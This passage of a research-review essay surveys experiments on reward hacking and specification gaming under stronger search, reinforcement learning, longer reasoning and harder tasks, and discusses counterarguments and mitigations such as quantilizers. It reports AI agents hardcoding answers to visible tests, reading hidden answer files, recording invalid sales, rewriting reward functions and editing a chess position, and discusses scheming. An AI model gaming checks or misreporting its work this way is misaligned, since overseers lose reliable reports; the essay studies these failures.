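Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, came closer to measuring violations. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain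 network size.

One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting. If it merges, all ten slow to 85 km/h. If it never merges, nine drive at 100 km/h and the other stands still, for an average of 90 km/h. Staying on the slip road therefore earns more reward, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

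Training time and precision of control also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control of the car lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. But when Riverraid agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game.

The researchers deliberately wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The study compares weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed reward and shows that the stronger agent can be the worse one.

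### Drawing more candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports a best-of-n test in which the true objective was getting the correct answer, rather than a high score from a gold reward model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

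When the researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers, accuracy on the maths problems with 512 candidates was 81.1 per cent, so the extra candidates were useful once the scorer stopped overrating strange ones. The experiment used a small model with a weak scorer, and Gui and colleagues found few such problems in searches of 32 answers. A wrong answer to a maths problem is also an ordinary failure rather than a violation.

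For coding agents, more search means more rounds of revision. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Held-out tests checked combinations of those features, which the written specification also required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The researchers call the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

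The study compared three ways of organising the search. Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program, but returns the version that scored best on the visible tests. AIDE builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Nearly every combination of agent and method came close to passing all the visible tests.

Extra search steps did not reliably close the gap. For the agents Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the most severe gaps often grew too. The typical gap was steadier with the Autoresearch method, but no method was best for every agent. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

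One run shows how more search can replace a good solution with a bad one. The task was to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a real one, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised each visible test and produced a stored answer, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE kept this program because its visible score was higher. If the search had stopped earlier, it would probably have returned the real compiler.

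### What the gap between the tests counts

Deliberate tricks like the stored answers were rare in SpecBench. Most large gaps came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, but their measure still includes it.

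A gap this large can easily arise without any gaming. Suppose every feature works by itself, and each connection between two features works 95 per cent of the time. A held-out test that depends on ten connections then passes only about 60 per cent of the time, 40 points below the pass rate for tests of single features.

When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work once the tests checked for it. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, probably because the combinations were hard to program. A compiler that Claude wrote under continuous human supervision, using a different set of tests, also had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones, which its tests had never covered.

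The measure can also miss problems. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and so does one that breaks a rule neither set of tests checks. Some test sets are small, too. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and a speed-up counted as real if it made a full training job run faster. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of these apparent failures may be legitimate improvements too small to matter. Doubling the speed of a component that takes 1 per cent of the running time makes the whole job only about 0.5 per cent faster, which measurement noise could hide.

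The SpecBench team may also have a commercial interest in the comparison. All four authors work at Weco AI, and three of them co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced AIDE, so AIDE appears to be the company's own method. However, the results do not consistently favour AIDE, and the stored-answer compiler counts against it.

### Training further with reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer-service assistant has to send every customer a link to rate it, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Two settings contain programming problems with one faulty test.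 In a data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty, so the model can either report this or make something up.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the coding settings, where the rate roughly quadrupled.

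Some of this increase may reflect skill, since several of the earlier models had trouble making enough progress on the data-entry task to game it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had learned specific tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and learned mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The two models' training after the base stage was entirely different, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the difference.

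In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the models themselves. Each model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It wrote its answer in one file and could also rewrite a second file, which contained the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed and the answer followed a basic format, but not on whether the arithmetic was correct. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

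The team then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. About 1.2 per cent of the examples contained cheating, because the team had kept every example that passed the test. The team then repeated the earlier reinforcement learning, and most of the larger models cheated. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in over 96 per cent of its final attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. The result of reinforcement learning therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand.

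A simplified calculation shows how a rare cheat can become common. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, cheating always earns the reward, and honest attempts earn it half the time. If each round of training makes behaviours more common in proportion to their average reward, the odds of cheating double every round, and the model cheats in most attempts after about ten rounds. If honest attempts succeed 95 per cent of the time, this takes about 135 rounds. Training cannot reinforce a cheat that the model never tries.

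On this account, forecasting when cheating will take over requires knowing both the starting rate of cheating and the success rate of honest work. *SimHack* (2026) reports that in its coding experiments, a higher starting rate did not necessarily make cheating take over sooner.

### Letting the model reason for longer

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long six models could reason before acting. For three of the models, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens and the high setting 16,000. All six gamed more often at the high setting. If reasoning length made no difference, this would happen about one time in 64. But the effect was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the models.

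Every model also had at least one setting in which it gamed less with more reasoning. In the sales task, extra reasoning made the Claude models less likely to record invalid sales, but made OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. The two Claude models gamed at their highest or joint-highest overall rate when they did not reason.

Mixed results make sense because time to think helps a model both find a loophole and reconsider using it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found a similar split inside models trained on some examples of reward hacking. Asking them to reason step by step strengthened internal signals associated with hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models.

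### Longer and harder tasks

In SpecBench, larger programs had larger gaps. The only published growth rate is for the most severe gaps, which grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Larger programs also have many more connections that can break through honest mistakes, so this trend is weak evidence of gaming.

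Longer tasks also give a system more opportunities to break a rule, so violations can be more common on them even if the system is no more likely to cheat at any given step.

Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven and found that shortcuts became more common in longer chains, with a jump at the fifth task. That was the first task whose result the agent could not check for itself, so the jump may have more to do with checking than with length. The jump also rests on few cases, since each model attempted five chains of each length and the average rate at length five was 8.1 per cent, or about five chains out of 65.

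Difficulty is easier to test than length, because researchers can make the legitimate solution harder without changing the shortcut. Thaman did this with larger files, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, which lengthened the typical legitimate solution from 12 actions to 23. Shortcuts became more common in all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

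*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with puzzles. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the researchers put the answer in a file the model could find, added a bug to the game's code, and automatically recorded whether the model used either. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two. They made the Tower of Hanoi harder by increasing the disks from three to seven, which raises the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. They made a sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling the starting positions more thoroughly.

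Most of the five models cheated more often at each higher level of difficulty. The team ran only ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and level, so one game changes a rate by ten percentage points, but the direction was similar across most combinations.

When the same team kept Wordle fixed but made the answer file harder to find, cheating became less common. Two models always used the file when the instructions gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. Cheating therefore seems to depend on how much effort it takes compared with honest play. In longer sessions, a model that had used the file once almost always used it again in later games.

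The prompts did not forbid reading other files, and adding a ban reduced cheating but did not end it. A person playing Wordle knows they shouldn't look up the answer, even if nobody says so, which makes the file containing the answer a good test of an unstated constraint. However, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model that opens the file may only be exploring.

### Using a more capable model

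In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues found that a larger network could do much worse. Gao and colleagues found no such effect in language models, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which are too few to establish a trend. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

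Recent models show no simple relationship either. On Thaman's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates (88.5 and 87.9 per cent), but Opus took no shortcuts while o3 took them in 11.8 per cent of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and shortcut rate is only about 0.26. On Roth and colleagues' puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of the games it played honestly and Gemma 4 31B won the smallest, yet both cheated at low rates, between 9 and 10 per cent.

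In SpecBench, models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. We would expect this if the gap mostly measures unfinished work, since a stronger model writes programs whose parts fit together. The result does not show that a stronger model would refuse to use a trick it found.

The networks in the traffic simulation learned only from the flawed reward, so extra capacity could only make them better at earning it. Developers train language models on many other things as well. A newer model usually differs from an older one in both ability and training, so comparisons between released models can't separate the effects of the two.

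The rate of cheating also depends on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) placed shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. On Thaman's standard tasks, no model's rate exceeded 13.9 per cent. The table therefore compares results only within each study.

| What increases | Direction found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates or search steps | With a flawed score, quality often rises and then falls; more steps do not reliably fix a coding agent's program | Strong for lost quality under weak reward models; weak for broken rules, with one clear case in SpecBench |
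| Length of reasoning | Slightly more gaming overall, but less in some settings | Weak; the effect is small and varies by model and task |
| Reinforcement learning | More gaming in all four before-and-after pairs, and in one comparison of two models with the same base; but only two of eight models learned to cheat in a controlled test | Moderate; earlier training has a large influence |
| Capability of the model | More gaming in some simulations with flawed rewards; no consistent direction among language models | Moderate evidence that ability alone is a poor guide |
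| Length or difficulty of the task | More gaming when honest work gets harder and the shortcut stays the same | Moderate for difficulty, from two studies; weak for length alone |

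## Why do capable systems often keep to rules nobody stated?

In most of the experiments that compared models, some models hardly ever broke the rule. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard office tasks. The argument that search leads to violations has five premises, and a system may behave well because one of them is false. Critics have proposed several reasons why this might be normal for language models.

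### Candidates learned from people

A route-finding program treats a flower bed like any other square on the map. A language model learned from text that people wrote, and people seldom write delivery plans that trample flowers. If someone asks it for a thousand ways to deliver a parcel, nearly all will probably use the path. A plan that breaks the rule may exist, and may even score best, but the model almost never proposes it, so premise 4, that the search is strong enough to reach a violation, does not hold.

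Belrose and Pope (2024) argue more broadly, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that training shapes virtually all AI systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning, to imitate some set of examples. On this view, the behaviour in those examples is the best guide to what the system will pursue. Khalifa and colleagues' results fit this well, since most of their larger models learned to cheat only after seeing worked examples that included some cheating.

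The protection weakens as selection gets stronger. AlphaGo's search played move 37 even though the policy network, trained on human games, rated the move very unlikely. Such a choice was welcome in Go, but Belrose and Pope describe a case where it would be unwelcome, although they use the case to make a different point. A hospital's software uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation and a second program to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a very large N, they expect it to pick something like a plan in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

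They find this reassuring because the software would not choose to blackmail the hospital or hack its own server. Such plans do not fit well with the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the training data. This seems right about blackmail. But a surgical plan that includes no surgery breaks perhaps the most basic unstated rule a hospital has, so the example supports the argument about search but counts against its more dramatic versions.

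Human habits are still a real safeguard when best-of-n uses a modest number of samples, because it can raise the probability of any one answer by at most a factor of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round changes what the model proposes in the next. In all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the version with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more often. Developers often add a KL penalty to slow the model's drift from its original behaviour. Human habits also include cheating at games and tests, so a model doesn't have to drift far to commit some violations.

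### Knowing what someone meant

A flight-booking program that sorts by price has no information about the wedding in Rome. A language model that has read the traveller's emails might work out that a cheap flight landing on Saturday afternoon is useless, and leave it out. This contradicts premise 5, that the system selects by score alone. Capable models can infer a great deal about what people want, which probably explains much of their good behaviour in everyday use.

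Recognising a shortcut as unwanted was enough to stop some models but not others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and went ahead anyway. o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly just before it edited the chess position. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported Vaid's faulty test every time it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

Evidence from inside language models also suggests that information can be present without controlling the output. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites two studies in which researchers could read the correct answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. False examples in the prompt caused this in one study, and a tendency to agree with the user caused it in the other. Neither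 study was about breaking rules, but both weaken the assumption that a model will act on everything it has worked out.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that changes the network during training, and the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. Turner (2022) therefore argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that the common description of these agents as trying to maximise reward is usually mistaken.

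Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner thinks the robot probably wouldn't try to press the button, because training never strengthened any tendency to aim for it. A robot that aims for tidy rooms could also predict that pressing the button would make it aim for button presses instead, leaving the rooms untidy.

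Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes, but most people want other things. Some learning algorithms have been proved to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner considers these proofs irrelevant to real agents because they depend on exploring so thoroughly that a real robot would quickly be destroyed.

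Turner argues against premise 5 for the trained agent, but not for the training process. The boat in CoastRunners didn't need to care about points to end up circling a lagoon. Circling earned points, so training strengthened it, and the boat never finished the race. The essay gives good reason to doubt that a trained agent will seize every new way of getting reward, but no reason to think that training will avoid loopholes. It also doesn't apply to best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring answer whatever is going on inside the model.

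Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without a model of consequences. It therefore does not cover planners such as MuZero, which compare predicted rewards before acting. The essay also does not settle what happens when training starts from a language model. That question matters more now than it did in 2022, because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and scoring before reinforcement learning begins. The agents in the OpenAI incident spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked.

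### Counting the ways to go wrong

Belrose and Pope mainly criticise an argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a report on scheming, the researcher Joe Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. By this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

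Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these pairs. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of them get even half the answers right. The network still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

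A network can memorise the training examples and fail on everything else, and researchers have produced such networks on purpose by rewarding failure on new examples. Ordinary training rarely finds them, so it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

This is a strong objection to inferring probabilities from a count of possibilities. It applies well to the results of Cross and colleagues, who proved that harmful proxies exist but didn't estimate how often training would produce one. The five-premise argument doesn't depend on counting, because a single violation is enough if it scores best and the search can reach it. The comparison with addition also has a weakness. Researchers can see when a network fails to add, and they have spent decades choosing methods that avoid this, but a schemer would pass the tests they use to choose those methods.

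### Strong solutions without a motive

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by Veedrac, offers a different reply to the claim that networks don't maximise anything. It imagines a language model with no wants, no memory and no plans, which only predicts helpful text. A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model replies with a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

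The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. Some copies of the model find that the copies are badly coordinated and write code to fix this, and the program grows into a large, self-improving search for paperclips. The model wrote the program because it was a good answer to the question, not because it wanted this outcome.

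The story separates the question of whether breaking a rule scores best, which depends only on the task, from the question of the system's motives. Its weakest step is the assumption that a model trained to predict plausible text would produce an answer so much better than anything it learned from. Veedrac concedes that nothing in training selected for this and calls it a coincidence. That step matters less now because people deliberately build and run programs of roughly this kind, such as coding agents that generate changes, run them and keep the best.

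### Looking for plans inside networks

Belrose and Pope doubt that a network would store a goal separately from its habits, because a planner that could accept any goal is harder to learn than habits that suit one task. Researchers have examined a few game-playing networks to see whether they plan.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with tree search. They removed the tree search, so the network chose each move in a single pass. They gave it about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate.

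If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter before anyone has moved. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the original puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied its internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this in a middle layer for the destination of the player's second move reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough, on average, to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would typically have reduced it only to about 37 per cent. A simple classifier could also identify the second move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

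This is good evidence of look-ahead but not of search, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. The evidence from Sokoban goes further. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a Sokoban agent that had learned without a built-in model of what its actions would do. They trained simple classifiers to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The readings together formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving.

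To test whether the agent used these plans, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the agent's internal values to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point it towards the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 56 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer and the type of level. After random changes of similar size, it did so in 4 to 34 per cent.

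Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its plans.

1. The network marks the first steps of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form.
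4. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 internal channels. Erasing the contents of those channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 planning channels cut it by 41.3 per cent. The network's planning is close to generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, although nobody programmed it to do this.

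These findings are compatible with Turner's claim, since the plans are about boxes and targets, not reward. But they make the claim less comforting, because a network that searches for ways to get boxes onto targets could find an unintended one, just as a network that searches for ways to get reward could.

There is less evidence about language models. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work that partly predicted a model's later words from its internal values but didn't focus on whether those values affected the model's choice of words. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether general agents learn to plan in general environments. Hidden planning may not matter much for the argument about search, because language-model agents can write their plans down and follow them.

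### When habit overrides look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same chess network and found that its look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still operated in these puzzles.

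About 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers seem to bias the network toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When the researchers adjusted one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

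This is the closest thing to an experiment on the first objection, that learned habits keep a system away from unusual solutions, although Leela learned its habits from games against itself, not from people. The habit was strong enough to override a checkmate that the network had already found. But when the researchers restored the tree search and gave it enough time, Leela found the overridden moves, so the habit had made them slower to find but not impossible. More search might overcome a habit of keeping off flower beds in the same way.

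### Failures with no direction

Language models often fail in ways that serve no purpose. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether the failures of more capable systems will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like an industrial accident. If they look like accidents, premise 4 is doubtful, because a system that loses track of what it is doing in a long task will rarely carry out a complicated violation.

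The paper splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance because the average answer is correct. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of this split based on KL divergence.

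Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were still much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

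A model that happens to ramble on a question is less consistent, but a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had no uniform effect either. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent as smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

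Incoherence in these results is the share of error that comes from variance, so higher incoherence does not necessarily mean more variance. If a better model cuts its squared bias from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

A more important limit is that, according to Hägele and colleagues, the tasks involved no meaningful gap between what the score rewarded and what its designers intended. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate the error as models improve, and they conclude that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. Some violations are consistent. On Roth and colleagues' puzzles, two models always used the answer file when the instructions gave its location.

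Random failures can also become systematic once something selects among them. Suppose a coding agent faces an impossible task and, in one attempt out of 50, happens to write code that fools the visible tests. The agent looks erratic on its own, but a loop that makes 100 attempts and keeps whatever passes will return a cheat about 87 per cent of the time. Averaging many answers reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32, whereas picking the highest-scoring answer favours the rare outliers that variance produces.

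### A review of the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examine the quality of the experiments rather than dispute any particular premise. They chose 19 influential studies of eight properties that might contribute to people losing control of AI, including reward hacking, deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment.

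Uuk and colleagues rate reward hacking as "weakly plausible", based on two studies that point the same way. One is Palisade's chess experiment, though they had doubts about its prompting, the small variety of prompts and an imprecise definition. In the other, from 2024, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in well under 1 per cent of cases, but it persisted after further training meant to remove it. Uuk and colleagues accept that models can do these things but question whether they would under ordinary conditions.

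The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. It is also less sensitive to new results than it may appear, because under the review's rules a property can be "highly plausible" only if at least one study earns that grade by itself. Twenty studies of middling quality that all agreed would therefore produce the same rating as two. With stricter scoring, the evidence on reward hacking would drop to "speculative".

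The doubts about realism are fair, and they also apply to many newer experiments, because researchers built most of them around a deliberate flaw. But the review's search for studies ended in August 2025, and it covers models only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't assess SpecBench (where stronger models had smaller gaps), Vaid's experiments or the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in a test, but nobody had planned for the scoring flaw or Hugging Face to be part of it.

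## Can the search be limited without losing its value?

The simplest way to keep the garden robot off the flowers is to make it compare only the two routes it started with, but this also prevents it from finding a better route than the couriers did. Researchers have proposed other limits that they hope will preserve more of the search's value.

### Forbidding the bad solution

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when a designer bans a violation, the search often finds a similar one. Once the highest-scoring plan is penalised, the next-best plan may be a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

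The article describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise the AI for forcing any mind-altering drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans instead, and then to advertise heroin. After a few more penalties it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and its behaviour seems fine. Later it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

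Arbital expects this pattern only when the system is searching for anything that meets a criterion, the options are too numerous and varied to check, and the designers cannot define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses has so few options that someone who bans the centre square can confirm that no other square does the same job. Chess has far too many options to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless list of banned moves.

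The article's evidence comes from people, who often respond to a new law by finding a profitable practice that barely complies with it. Krcah's jumping creatures are a closer match, since ruling out tall towers led the search to somersaulting poles. But GenProg produced working repairs once its users closed the loopholes.

The difference probably depends on how many loopholes there are. Suppose 1,000 unacceptable plans score higher than the best acceptable one, and each new rule excludes a tenth of those that remain. After 20 rules, about 120 are left, and a strong enough search will return one of them. Removing them all takes about 66 rules. If there are only ten such plans and each rule excludes half of those that remain, four rules are enough.

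Arbital's article recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. A critic commenting on the article agrees that patching won't work but doubts that sensible developers would try to build an advanced AI by maximising a goal with a list of exceptions. The reply is that other designs will probably also end up maximising something over a large set of options. Today's coding agents give this reply some support, since a loop that keeps whichever program passes the most tests is still maximising a score.

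### Asking for enough

Another idea is to give the AI a fixed target instead of asking for as much as possible. Armstrong's widget-making AI, for example, could be asked for 15 widgets. Economists call this satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

Armstrong's objection is that the world is uncertain. Suppose the score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Breakdowns and late deliveries make w vary, so the AI has to compare expected scores:

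expected score = −variance − (mean − 15)².

A plan that makes 15 widgets on average scores −4 if the standard deviation is 2 and −0.01 if it is 0.1. The AI therefore still gains from tighter control, which could mean building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

Widening the target doesn't solve this. If any output from 12 to 18 counts as a success and output is normally distributed, the looser plan succeeds about 87 per cent of the time and the tighter one practically always.

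A target does make the incentive to take more control much smaller, though. Perfect control is worth only 4 points more than the ordinary plan, so a 5-point penalty for taking over a supplier would outweigh the gain. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter an AI that maximises output and sees a way to make 10⁶⁰ widgets. Even with a target, someone still has to think of the penalty.

A designer could also tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of making 15 widgets. Once a plan meets that threshold, gaining more control wouldn't improve its rating. But a plan to take over the world would also pass, and the rule doesn't specify which passing plan the AI should choose. The AI will choose an ordinary plan if its search happens to look at ordinary plans first.

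### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer replaces that lucky ordering with a definite rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to maximising. The motivating example is an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

1. Start from a base policy, such as a model of what human traders do.
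2. Rank its possible actions by the proxy objective.
3. Keep the best fraction q of them, measured by how often the base policy would take them.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

The guarantee follows from step 4, because a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The expected harm from anything the proxy objective leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base policy, even if nobody has identified that harm. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes one time in a million would happen at most one time in 10,000.

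Taylor also proved that no other method can achieve a higher average proxy score under the same limit. Best-of-100 sampling raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 100, as does a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the answer it selects has an average rank of 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.995 for the quantilizer.

The next table shows the trade-off when the base policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

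| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base policy | Highest possible chance of a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | no protection |

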